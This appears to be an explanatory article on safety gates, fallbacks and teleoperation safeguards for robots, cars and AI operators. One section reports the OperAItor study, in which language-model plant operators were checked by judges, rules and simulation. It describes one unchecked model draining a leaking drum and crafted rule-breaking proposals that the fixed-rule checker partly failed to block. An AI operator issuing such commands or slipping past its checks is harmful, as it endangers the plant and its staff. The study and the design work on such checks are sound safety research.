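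The 2025 paper applies this design to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. A neural network steers, and the fallback drives at no more than half a metre per second towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead. To estimate the recoverable set, Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In the set they chose, the fallback never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They subtracted 5 centimetres, the furthest the robot can travel in one control period, and set the switching limit at 0.631 metres. They used the slowest recovery time, 12.45 seconds, as the dwell time.

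They then tested the design in a more detailed simulator with a network whose training they had deliberately cut short. Alone, the network strayed 2.753 metres from a track with square corners. With the decision module and the fallback, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres. This was well above the predicted 0.681 metres, because the million simulations behind the prediction used random paths without corners as sharp as these. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit only because the prediction had left a margin. The protection also slowed the robot. On the same track, a fully trained network averaged 0.73 metres per second alone and 0.49 with the fallback.

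The recoverable set is difficult to compute because an error in either direction causes problems. If the computed set is too large, the module may hand over too late, and if it is too small, the module hands over unnecessarily and the better controller is hardly used. A traditional method is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the machine settles, but this often yields a simple ellipsoid much smaller than the real set. The fallback's abilities also vary with the conditions, so a single set that holds for every curve in the path has to allow for the worst one.

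In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues do most of the computation before the robot moves. They first prove that the fallback controller stabilizes the robot from any state in a small ellipsoid. Then they divide the other states into cells and compute reachable sets to find the cells from which the robot safely enters the ellipsoid. If a cell fails, the software splits it and checks the smaller cells, up to a fixed depth. It does this separately for each range of path curvature. While moving, the robot estimates which curves lie ahead and accepts only states that are recoverable on all of them, so it doesn't have to allow for sharp bends on a straight pavement.

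The newer design also has several fallbacks, and a command may run if at least one of them could recover from the resulting state. In the tests, the fallbacks were versions of one steering method with different settings. Predicting one step ahead was enough for safety in an idealised simulation. For the real robot, the team used a more realistic simulator to determine how far ahead the decision module had to predict. The proof covers only the robot as the equations describe it, so the prediction has to be long enough to make up for what they leave out. On the real robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

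### Five ways of checking an AI operator

*OperAItor* shows that stricter checks don't always lead to better results. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and separates the products in a distillation column. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater or a leaking drum. The plant stopped in 18 of them when it had no AI operator. The AI operator was a language model that received the alarms and a diagnosis and proposed up to three commands at a time. Before any command ran, the software tested whether it was well-formed and within its permitted range.

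One of the five arrangements had no further check. In another, the same language model judged its own proposal in a second call. A third simulated the next 30 minutes and looked for a command that would restore normal operation, or at least improve on doing nothing. In the fourth, the model had to fill in a form for each command, and the software checked the form against a sequence of fixed rules named ADMIT. The rules tested whether the form was complete (T0), whether the evidence came from the trusted log (T1), whether the model had named the hazard (T2), and whether authority, operating mode and written procedures allowed the command (T3). The fifth added a simulation (T4) and rejected a command if the plant would cross a shutdown limit or if the safety margin would shrink too much compared with doing nothing.

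When a check rejected a proposal, the model could try again, up to four proposals in all. The table shows in how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped. In the first column of results, the model could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the others, it made one decision per fault unless a serious new alarm or pump failure occurred.

| Check before a command runs | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
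|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

No check was best for every model. For Mistral, the choice of check made no difference to the number of stops. Using a language model as judge made results worse in two of the five columns and better in one. Simulation helped most when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening, probably because the model then had more chances to do harm. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unchecked model lowered the target for the drum's level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without any AI operator. The command was well-formed and within its range, so only a check of its consequences could have caught it. With simulation,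 the operator instead reduced the flow through the plant and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

The largest improvement, from 13 stops to 7 for Llama with fixed rules, is harder to interpret. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model gave no command, while the version with fixed rules started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. A check that only removes commands can't add one, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the form the model had to fill in and the feedback it received. Vyas and Mercangöz also caution that they compared complete arrangements, so they can't credit the result to the rules alone.

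The fixed rules also let some bad commands through. In a separate test, a program submitted 20 proposals written to break the rules, and the checker blocked 12. Another analysis covered four scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling, and no single permitted command kept the plant within its limits. Even if a checker correctly rejected every command in those scenarios, the plant would still stop, so the checker also needs a way to call for help or begin a controlled shutdown.

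The simulated checks had an unrealistic advantage because they used an exact copy of the plant, including its true state. The plant's clock also stopped while the model and the checker worked. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The study provides stronger evidence that a check can improve or worsen the outcome than it does for preferring any one of the five checks.

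### Changes between the check and the execution

On a real machine, conditions keep changing while the checker works. *Cognitive Admission Control*, by He and Yu, tests this with a simulated database failover, in which a standby database takes over from the main one. They ran seven controllers through 30 variations of each of 13 scenarios, for a total of 2,730 trials. A separate part of the program recorded whether each action did harm, regardless of what the controller or the database had reported.

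In one scenario, the standby goes offline after the controller has collected its evidence but before the last check. When the full controller approves an action, it issues a certificate listing the conditions that must still hold when the action starts. In the last check, it tested these conditions again and stopped all 30 attempts. A version without this check went ahead and did harm all 30 times. A simpler controller, which issued no certificate but took fresh readings just before acting, also stopped all 30. The protection therefore came from repeating the check as late as possible, and the certificate added nothing in this case.

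Over all 13 scenarios, a controller that checked only authority and fixed limits did harm in 180 of its 390 trials. The controller that took fresh readings did harm in 30, all of them in the case with three sources and one shared fault. The full controller did none. It and the controller with fresh readings each completed 120 actions safely, but both also refused 30 safe actions because evidence was unavailable. On a robot, such refusals would mean stopping unnecessarily. These numbers aren't failure rates, because He and Yu designed the scenarios around their controller's features. The 30 variations mostly change names and the amount of missing data, so 30 successes out of 30 show that the program handles one situation consistently.

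None of the trials covers a change in conditions after the last check, while the command is in transit. He and Yu suggest that the receiving system could test the conditions itself when it acts, or that a transaction could keep them from changing until the action is complete. A motor controller could do something similar to the first by refusing a command that has expired or that conflicts with its latest clearance reading. A transaction cannot keep a warehouse worker from moving, so the robot depends on the delay and the margin in its stopping-distance formula to cover anything that happens after the last test.

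### When the verdict only goes into the log

In verification-only mode, a late verdict does no harm because the robot doesn't wait for it, so engineers can try checks that would be far too slow to control the robot. With GPT-5 nano making one decision per fault, a decision in *OperAItor* took about 28 seconds with fixed rules and 118 seconds with simulation. At 1.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot would travel about 34 metres in the first case and 142 metres in the second. The controller by He and Yu took about 5 to 27 milliseconds in a typical run, depending on how much evidence it had to check, not counting the time to collect that evidence. The robot would move at most about 3 centimetres in those milliseconds.

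Engineers therefore have to measure the delay even when it does no harm, using the robot's own computer under full load. The slowest verdicts matter more than the average. In the 2026 tests by Jäger and colleagues, the worst case took almost 150 times as long as the average. If the check would add a tenth of a second before the robot can brake, t rises from 0.25 to 0.35 seconds and the stopping distance from 0.95 to 1.07 metres. An "accept" that arrives after the command should have started has to count as a missing verdict, even if it is correct.

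Several checkers can also judge the same command. A shadow checker can run every test and record all the results, whereas an enforcing gate can stop at the first failed test because it has to reach only one decision. At a clearance of 1.0 metre, the stopping-distance test accepts the planner's command, while the barrier condition and the recoverability test reject it. Engineers can infer from this disagreement that the problem lies in the next moment, not the present one. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all three tests may use the same map.

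Some checks behave differently when they can't affect the machine. In *OperAItor*, the model can revise a rejected proposal. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions with the simulation check, the checker accepted its first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions, but later attempts and the best available compromise kept the plant running in 15 of the 20 scenarios. A shadow system that records only first proposals may therefore badly underrate a useful model. If the checker sends its rejections back to the model, the log has to separate the revised proposals from the originals.

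Simplex poses another problem because each decision depends on the ones before it. In live use, one rejection would have put the delivery robot's fallback in charge for 12.45 seconds. In shadow mode, the network would keep proposing a command every twentieth of a second, and the checker could reject up to 249 in that time. To estimate how often the fallback would have taken over, engineers have to count such a run as one handover. Even then, the estimate is rough, because the fallback would have driven the robot differently from the operator.

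## How teleoperated machines are kept safe

While the planner runs in shadow, the checks on its commands don't protect the warehouse, because the operator's commands are the ones that move the robot. She may be sending them from another building or city. Safety depends on how the robot responds when her commands are late, mistaken or missing.

### The station, the link and the machine

A teleoperation system consists of an operator station, a communication link and the machine. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses this division for road vehicles. Each part adds delay. On the machine, it takes time for a camera to capture an image, for a computer to compress it, and for the motors to respond to commands. The link carries images one way and commands the other, and messages queue when the network is busy.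 At the station, a computer has to decode and display the image, and then the operator has to notice something and decide what to do.

The machine, the operator and the link between them fail in different ways, and the link is the hardest to secure. Engineers can add a second camera or a spare computer to the machine, and an employer can train the operator and give her breaks. The link depends on mobile masts and on how many other people are using them, which the vehicle's maker can't control. A second modem makes an outage less likely, but Brettin and colleagues argue that redundancy can't guarantee a connection.

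The distance a machine travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. The survey *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* gives about 100 milliseconds as a typical round trip on the internet. In that time, the warehouse robot moves 12 centimetres at 1.2 metres per second, and a car moves 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. If a busy network increases the delay to half a second, the robot moves 60 centimetres and the car 6.9 metres.

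The operator's reaction time usually adds more delay than the link. Suppose she needs one second to notice a pallet and pull back the joystick, and the link adds a tenth of a second. The delay in the stopping-distance formula then rises from 0.25 to at least 1.1 seconds, and the free floor the robot needs rises from 0.95 to at least 1.97 metres.

Operators who notice a delay tend to move a little, wait for the result and then move again. Researchers described this habit in the 1960s, and according to the survey it greatly affected the speed of the robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition whose organisers deliberately restricted the communication link. The habit works in an empty aisle, but a car in traffic can't stop after every movement.

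### Who performs the driving task

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes real-time steering, braking and accelerating in the "dynamic driving task". A remote driver performs part or all of this task, and the vehicle doesn't need to be able to drive itself. In remote assistance, the automated driving system performs the task and gets advice only when it meets a situation it can't manage. If the link fails, a remotely driven vehicle has no driver, while a remotely assisted one is still driven by its automated system, though perhaps in the situation that prompted the request for help.

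Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says its staff only assist the cars. In its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), quoted by Futurism, the company says staff answer requests from the car with "advice which the system can decide to use or reject". About 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, too few to steer every car at once. Waymo also wrote to Senator Ed Markey that it had not used remote driving to perform driving tasks, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

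Here the human is the proposer, and the on-board system is an enforcing gate. The gate can reject only advice that conflicts with something the car can perceive for itself, so it protects well against advice to drive into a visible obstacle but poorly against false information that the car can't check. If the car asks a person the colour of a traffic light because its cameras can't make it out, it has no independent grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that a person who tells the car the colour of a light is doing part of the driving task, whoever is formally in charge, and adds that this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

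The dispute involves more than one company. In February 2026, Senator Markey put 14 questions to seven operators, and his office described the role of remote assistants as important and little understood in a report. Aurora, one of the seven, replied that under the industry guidance it follows, remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task.

### Between the operator's hand and the motors

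The warehouse operator drives the robot remotely, so the robot needs protection from her mistakes as well as from link failures. Engineers combine several safety mechanisms because none catches every problem.

A robot should take commands from one operator at a time. If two stations send speeds to the same motor controller, it may follow whichever message came last, and the robot jerks between the two sets of commands. A program on the robot can prevent this by granting control to one station and discarding messages from all others until that station releases or loses control. Switching between automatic and manual control also needs care. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a bolt-tightening robot in which a supervisor program manages every such switch. The operator engages the hand controller when its stylus points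 the same way as the robot's tool, because otherwise the tool could swing round to match the stylus.

A single operator's commands can still arrive too late to be safe. The forum thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* describes how commands pile up when a wireless link stalls and then arrive in a burst, so the robot carries out instructions meant for where it was a moment ago. Commands therefore need an expiry time, but the clocks on the robot and at the station may disagree. In one contributor's solution, the robot stamps each video frame with its own time. With each command, the station sends back the stamp of the last frame the operator received before issuing it. The robot ignores the command if that stamp is more than, say, 500 milliseconds behind its clock.

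This method measures the age of the picture the operator acted on, which matters more than the age of the message because a command only a few milliseconds old can still respond to a picture that froze two seconds ago. The contributor concedes that the method leaves out the operator's reaction time, since the frame that made her move the joystick is older than the one on the screen when she moves it. A fixed limit also suits only one speed. Half a second may be tolerable for the warehouse robot, but it is probably too long for a car at 50 km/h, which travels nearly 7 metres in that time.

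A watchdog is a timer on the robot that restarts with every command and triggers a response if it runs out before the next one arrives. Stale commands would also restart it, so the robot has to discard them before they reach the timer. A short time limit stops the robot for every brief gap in the Wi-Fi, while a long one lets it travel further with nobody in control. According to a contributor to the thread, the standard ROS 2 controllers for wheeled robots already drop commands with old timestamps and set the speed to zero when no fresh command arrives, and newer versions don't accept unstamped commands.

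The developer who started the thread has written an extra guard that also compares each command with the robot's measured movement. After a disturbance, it waits for a new run of commands and measurements before letting any commands through. It checks 20 times a second, so it intervenes within about 50 milliseconds. The demonstration in the thread uses a simulated robot and artificial network faults, and the score that triggers the guard is based on the developer's own hypothesis. It is therefore still unclear how useful the guard would be on a real robot.

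Another contributor pointed out that many robots can't safely drop to zero speed instantly when commands stop arriving, and the developer agreed that a 500-kilogram machine should slow down gradually. When the bolting robot loses the link, it keeps following the last reference it received, and its controller yields when the tool meets resistance. This works if the reference is a position, because the arm reaches it and stays there, but a wheeled robot that keeps following its last speed will drive until it hits something. For a similar reason, one team in the thread switched from sending speeds over Wi-Fi to sending relative positions.

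The robot can also slow down as the link gets worse. With 2 metres of clear floor and a total delay of 1.1 seconds, it can travel at 1.22 metres per second and still stop with its full margin. If the delay grows by half a second, the limit falls to 0.95 metres per second. Brettin and colleagues describe a system by Neumeier and Facchi that adapts a car's speed to the network and plans routes only where the connection is good enough. Such limits help when the link degrades gradually, but they don't protect against a sudden loss of connection unless the robot always drives slowly enough to stop safely when that happens.

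### Safeguards that overrule the operator

An onboard safeguard works without the link or the operator's attention. If the robot brakes for the pallet by itself, its stopping distance drops from 1.97 metres back to 0.95. The vehicle with the "safeguarder" mentioned earlier worked this way. Its software also checked for rollover, low power and stalled motors, which an operator may not notice through a camera.

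The RAVEN II, a surgical robot used for research, provides an older example of checking commands just before execution. Alemzadeh and colleagues showed in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016) that malicious commands could get past the robot's own safety checks and make its arms jump. As a defence, they used a model of the robot's dynamics to compute each command's physical effect, so that the software could stop a dangerous command before the arm moved. Such a check is also useful against dangerous commands caused by a surgeon or a software fault, because it depends only on the predicted movement.

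Many newer systems adjust the operator's command instead of stopping it. A common method, which *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* sets out, takes a weighted average:

final command = (1 − α)u + αr

The robot executes the command (1 − α)u + αr, where u is the operator's command, r is the command computed by the robot's software, and α is the weight given to the software. One choice is α = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the robot's distance from the software's estimate of the operator's goal and D is the distance at which help begins. If D is 2 metres and the robot is half a metre from that goal, α is 0.75. If the operator then commands 0.5 metres per second and the software computes 0.2, the robot moves at 0.275 metres per second.

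Averaging the operator's command with the software's makes a robot easier to steer, but it can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the operator steers left around a trolley and the software steers right, the average goes straight into the trolley. Sun's (2025) master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions*, describes a controller that avoids this by requiring the final command to meet safety conditions. The controller combines the operator's input with a suggested target, then looks for the best command that satisfies barrier conditions like those in the previous section. The suggestion has a strong influence only when it is close to where the operator is already heading, so she keeps control during large movements.

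Sun reports that this controller kept the arm clear of obstacles in cluttered simulated scenes, both on preset movements and with human users. However, the user study had only 12 trials per controller in each scene, and the position of every obstacle is known in simulation. On the warehouse robot, the same method would depend on the map and sensors to locate obstacles, and an operator who can see that the map is wrong would need a way to overrule the safeguard.

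### Why force feedback can make a robot unstable

Some hand controllers push back when the robot's arm meets resistance, so the operator feels what the robot touches. Delay in the link is more troublesome with these controllers, because the operator's hand and the robot's arm push on each other through it.

Suppose the arm presses on a springy surface that resists with 10 newtons for every centimetre of depth. The operator pushes 5 centimetres in at 10 centimetres per second and withdraws at the same speed. Without a delay, she puts 1.25 joules into the spring and gets 1.25 joules back. If the force reaches her hand a tenth of a second late, she feels too little resistance on the way in and too much push on the way out, so she puts in 0.8 joules and gets back 1.65. The motor in the hand controller supplies the extra 0.85 joules, which can throw her hand back and start another, harder contact,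 until after a few repetitions the arm is bouncing on the surface.

*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* warns that round trips of about 100 milliseconds can be enough to cause instability, either through the controller itself or because the operator overcorrects errors that she sees late. Passivity methods prevent the surplus by keeping account of energy. Power is force f multiplied by velocity v, and a component is passive if the total that flows into it never falls below a fixed limit:

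∫₀ᵗ f v dτ ≥ −E(0)

A component is passive if it never gives back more energy than it stored at the start, E(0), plus what it has received since. If the operator, the link, the robot and the surroundings are all passive, so is the whole system. A plain delay isn't passive, so engineers have to change the signals they send. With wave variables, each side transmits a combination of force and velocity, and the waves leaving a component may not carry more energy than the waves entering it. An energy tank is part of the robot's software that tracks the available energy and prevents the controller from using more.

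The early methods assumed a constant delay, but delays on the internet vary. One remedy is to estimate the longest likely delay and hold every message until that much time has passed since it was sent. This makes the robot predictable but slow to respond. The survey notes that, more generally, stability conflicts with a faithful sense of touch, and that a passive system may still perform badly. Passivity also limits only energy, so a stable arm can still press on the wrong thing.

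### When a remotely driven car loses its link

A warehouse robot can usually brake and wait, but braking on a road may cause an accident. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a common fallback for remotely driven cars, which is to brake to a standstill as soon as the connection fails.

The team took its starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. It picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and treated the vehicle in front as the remotely driven one. When that vehicle lost its link, it immediately braked at either 3.41 metres per second squared, a firm rate well short of an emergency stop, or half that rate. The driver behind began braking after a fixed reaction time. In one version, this driver braked at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared. In the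 other, the driver braked at up to that rate, following a standard traffic-flow formula that adjusts braking to the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles. The table shows the percentage of starting scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Firm braking ahead, full-rate driver | Firm braking ahead, traffic-flow driver | Gentle braking ahead, full-rate driver | Gentle braking ahead, traffic-flow driver |
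|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 s | 8.06 | 8.74 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.5 s | 27.44 | 46.65 | 6.24 | 7.19 |
| 2.0 s | 49.04 | 73.09 | 19.12 | 34.96 |
| 2.5 s | 65.13 | 86.09 | 37.44 | 82.63 |

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, that is 27.8 metres. The figures for firm braking and a full-rate driver therefore largely reflect how many people on this street left too small a gap. Stronger brakes don't solve the problem if both cars use them. With both cars braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and a one-second reaction time, the traffic-flow driver still collided in 10.25 per cent of scenes.

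These percentages aren't crash rates. Successive video frames of the same two vehicles count as separate scenes, and the simulation doesn't estimate how often a link fails or how often someone is following closely. The traffic-flow formula wasn't designed to model crashes, and the simulated drivers can't swerve or benefit from automatic emergency braking. The researchers present the work as a plausibility check. I would not read more into it, but it is enough to show that braking whenever the link goes silent needs its own justification.

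Drivers in ordinary traffic usually brake suddenly for a reason that others can see, such as a red light or a child stepping into the road. When a remotely driven car brakes because its radio link has failed, the driver behind can't see why. Brettin and colleagues therefore expect the resulting rear-end collisions to add to existing ones. These new collisions would be worse if the vehicle behind were a lorry. Even if the remotely driven car were empty, the lorry's driver could be injured, or the impact could push the car into pedestrians on the pavement.

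Braking more gently after the connection is lost makes the car less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something ahead. From 50 km/h, halving the deceleration doubles the braking distance from 28 to 57 metres, and nobody is steering. On a bend, a car that brakes in a straight line leaves its lane. Driver-assistance features can't simply take over, because automatic emergency braking responds only to an imminent collision and lane-keeping systems need a human supervisor, which the car no longer has.

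Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed showing the operator the path on which the car would brake if the link failed, a "free corridor" that she has to keep clear of obstacles. The method helps with dangers ahead but not with the car behind. She may have to drive unreasonably slowly if the corridor is long, while a short one requires hard braking, which endangers anyone following. A pedestrian hidden by a parked van may also step into a corridor that looked empty.

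### Remote control only where the car can stop itself

Brettin and colleagues (2026) accept that links will fail, so they propose that people teleoperate a vehicle only in conditions where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. They call these conditions the teleoperation operational design domain. The rule resembles Simplex switching, in which a machine enters only states from which its fallback controller can recover.

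The paper disputes a common industry claim that remote operators extend the places where automated vehicles can go. Its main example is an automated car that reaches roadworks it wasn't designed for and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car, so the automated system would have to do it in the conditions for which it had just requested help. The company could reply that the roadworks are within the system's domain after all, but then it's unclear why the car needed an operator.

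The proposed solution is a separate on-board system whose only job is to bring the vehicle to a stable stop. Suppose the automated driving system can handle a dry motorway but not rain or snow, while the separate system can stop the vehicle in dry weather or rain but not in snow. A remote operator may then take over when it rains but not when it snows. Engineers would no longer have to show that the mobile network meets strict automotive safety requirements, because the safety argument would rely on the on-board system. They would still measure network coverage, mainly to avoid interrupting journeys.

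The proposal is hard to carry out because a system that assesses its surroundings and chooses a safe place to stop, with no human to correct it, counts as Level 4 automation. The paper acknowledges this and notes that companies often turn to teleoperation to avoid the difficulties of Level 4. Stopping safely is a narrower task than driving to a destination, although roadworks may offer few good places to stop. The proposal also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, an international standard that treats the stopping manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system, not of a separate system.

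Even such a system would leave some difficulties. The car may not detect that heavier rain has taken it outside its domain. The least risky manoeuvre available may still be too risky, for example if the car can only stop in a fast lane. The paper suggests that emergencies and disaster rescue might justify driving outside the domain, which would need further study. Its proposal is a sensible design rule, but it is supported by a worked example and no experiments, so the paper does not show that anyone can build the stopping system at a reasonable price. One of the four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company, as the paper discloses.

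### What the law requires

Germany has a specific ordinance for remotely driven vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows teleoperation trials on public roads for five years, according to the law firm CMS's article *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The English text of an earlier draft is titled *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024).

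The two Braunschweig papers describe the ordinance's main conditions for remote driving. Companies may drive vehicles remotely only within an approved operating area, whose description covers the roads, network coverage, weather, time and traffic. The vehicle's owner, the department responsible for it and the remote operator must each meet set requirements. The vehicle must also have a system for a minimal risk manoeuvre that is separate from automatic emergency braking. But the ordinance doesn't specify what this system must be able to do, so a company can't tell from that requirement alone whether braking in a straight line would satisfy it.

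German law treats assistance to automated vehicles separately. The Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lets a human "technical supervisor" deactivate such a vehicle or approve its manoeuvres. The vehicle must enter a state of minimal risk when it reaches its limits. Brettin and colleagues find it unclear how this duty fits with the vehicle calling a remote operator at that moment and continuing to drive.

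Two British documents from 2023, neither of them law, address what should happen when a remotely driven car loses its connection. The Law Commission advised the government that a car stopping in its lane might be struck from behind. It recommended that companies deal with this in their safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, and left developers to show that their solution works. BSI Flex 1886, a technical guide, goes further and says the vehicle should have enough self-driving ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails, and that stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in ...".

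### Where the shadow planner attaches

The shadow planner should run on the machine, where it receives sensor data before compression and transmission. It keeps receiving the data after the link fails, so the log covers the seconds when the fallback controller is in charge. A planner at the operator's station would work from the same delayed video as the operator and would lose that video when the link failed.

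The recorder has to log the operator's command when it arrives and again after the safeguards have processed it. Otherwise an engineer might attribute a stop to the operator when the software made it. The records should stay on the machine while the operator is driving, because uploading them over the link that carries the video would leave less bandwidth for the video.

Checking and logging the planner's commands doesn't make the robot safer during the trial. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle and the operator hasn't noticed it. The planner proposes stopping, the checker accepts the proposal, the software logs an "accept", and the robot drives into the pallet on the operator's command. The checker correctly accepted the planner's command, but it didn't check the operator's, and a rejection wouldn't have stopped the robot anyway.

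A team that counts the shadow checker as a layer of protection may therefore accept a slower watchdog or a higher speed limit, which makes the robot more dangerous. To protect the warehouse, the checker would have to block the operator's unsafe commands before they reach the robot, and engineers would have to show that it is fast and reliable enough to do so.

When the link fails, control has to pass to a fallback controller that engineers have verified for those conditions, even if the unproven planner would probably have done better. The temptation to let the planner drive is greatest then, because it is already running, with a clear view of the aisle and a command ready. But no operator could correct it while the link is down.

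### What the operator should see

The bolting robot's operator needs to see the software's planned movements. She can rehearse them on a 3D model and must validate each step before the robot continues. In a shadow trial, the operator has nothing to approve, and seeing the planner's proposals may change how she drives.

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reference paths affect how people operate a robot remotely. Participants aimed a laboratory robot arm by remote control, with and without paths to guide them. They went more directly for the target and tolerated more risk without a path, and their behaviour also varied with the kind of path provided. The evidence is weak because the study was small and the guided trials always came after the unguided ones, so practice could explain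 part of the difference. The study gives no reason to think that guidance is harmful.

The checker's verdicts can also distract the operator. If the planner proposes ten commands a second and the checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, a warning light would flash needlessly six times a minute, and she would soon learn to ignore it. If the checker is more accurate, she may instead come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that her own driving is safe, even though the checker is judging the planner's commands rather than hers.

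During a trial, the operator's screen should show what she needs for driving, such as the age of the video, the state of the link and whether she has control. A small indicator can confirm that the planner is isolated from the motors. The planner's proposals and the verdicts on them can go to an engineer at another desk. If the team believes a warning could prevent an injury, it should give the operator that warning, test it as a separate safety function, and record when it was on, since it may have influenced her driving.

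## Comparing the unexecuted command with what was done

By the end of a shift, the log contains the planner's commands next to the operator's, and engineers want to know which were better. But the motors carried out only the operator's commands, so every outcome in the log resulted from her driving.

Suppose the operator drives down an aisle at 0.8 metres per second while the planner proposes 1.2. After five seconds the robot has travelled 4 metres, but with the planner driving it would have travelled 6, putting it 2 metres ahead of the real sensors. A worker then steps out of a side aisle at the 5.5-metre mark. The operator sees him 1.5 metres ahead and brakes. With the planner driving, the front of the robot would already have been half a metre past him. He might have walked into its side, or heard it coming and waited. The camera footage can't show which, because it recorded him reacting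 to the slower robot.

Engineers can compare the unexecuted command with the executed one at each instant, ignoring their consequences. They can also let a virtual robot continue along the planner's path, or replay the moment in a simulator where people and vehicles react. Each successive method captures more of what the unexecuted command would have caused, but requires more assumptions.

### One outcome, four controllers

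The same problem arises outside robotics. When engineers train a language model by trial and error, a controller can adjust settings during training, such as how varied the model's sampled answers are. In *FSPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four such controllers the same recorded measurements from 150 intervals of training. For each interval, every controller recommended a conservative, balanced or exploratory action, but nobody carried it out. In a separate simulated benchmark, the researchers let the same four controllers act.

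| Controller | Kinds of action it recommended in the replay | Tokens used in the replayed record | Progress per unit of cost when it acted in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3 | 70,003 | 1.56 |
| Fixed rule | 2 | 70,003 | 1.35 |
| Learns as it goes | 3 | 70,003 | 1.78 |
| Feedback formula | 1 | 70,003 | 2.19 |

The token count is the same in every row because the recorded training used those tokens whatever the controllers recommended. The model's error also fell by about 0.03 on average during the recorded intervals, but none of the four controllers caused that. Their results differed only when their recommendations were carried out. The replay is still useful for describing the controllers' behaviour. It shows that the feedback formula recommended the same kind of action in all 150 intervals, which its developers would probably want to know before using it.

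### Comparing the commands moment by moment

In the simplest method, the planner starts from the robot's real position and speed at every step, and software compares the planner's command with the operator's. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) describes the Shadow System, a framework for cars that records the human driver's and the automated system's commands independently. Engineers then look for problems in the situations where the two behave differently, such as when they steer differently in the same traffic.

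The difference between two commands is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Many planners propose a path for the next few seconds, and the usual measure for paths is the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the planned position at the i-th of N sample times, and qᵢ is the position the machine reached. The final displacement error is the distance between the two positions at the last sample. If the planner proposes driving in a straight line at 1.2 metres per second, the operator drives the same line at 0.8, and the software samples every half second for four seconds, the distance grows from 0.2 metres at the first sample to 1.6 at the last. The average error is 0.9 metres and the final error is 1.6.

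Those numbers are the same whether the aisle is empty or blocked. With 10 metres of clear floor, either speed is fine. With 1 metre, the stopping-distance formula gives 0.95 metres at the planner's speed and 0.60 at the operator's, so the planner would have 5 centimetres to spare and the operator 40. Comparing spare distances is therefore more informative than comparing speeds. Large disagreements can also be harmless. If the planner passes a trolley on the left and the operator on the right, the paths may be 2 metres apart and equally good.

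The operator's delay also creates disagreements. With the reaction time and link delay used earlier, her command arrives about 1.1 seconds after the event that caused it, while the onboard planner may respond within a quarter of a second. If both brake for the same pallet, the log shows the planner commanding a stop for most of a second before the operator does. Engineers can shift one record in time before comparing them, but they should also keep the unshifted version, because in a real emergency the earlier braking would be an advantage.

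Even a correctly timed comparison treats the operator as the standard, and she can be wrong. *Verification and validation*, a web page on research into the safety of automated vehicles, describes another standard, a computer model of a careful and competent driver. By that standard, an automated vehicle is to blame for a collision if the model would have avoided it in the same scenario. Engineers could run such a model alongside the planner and check its output when the planner and the operator disagree. The model would share some of the planner's weaknesses if both used the same map and sensors.

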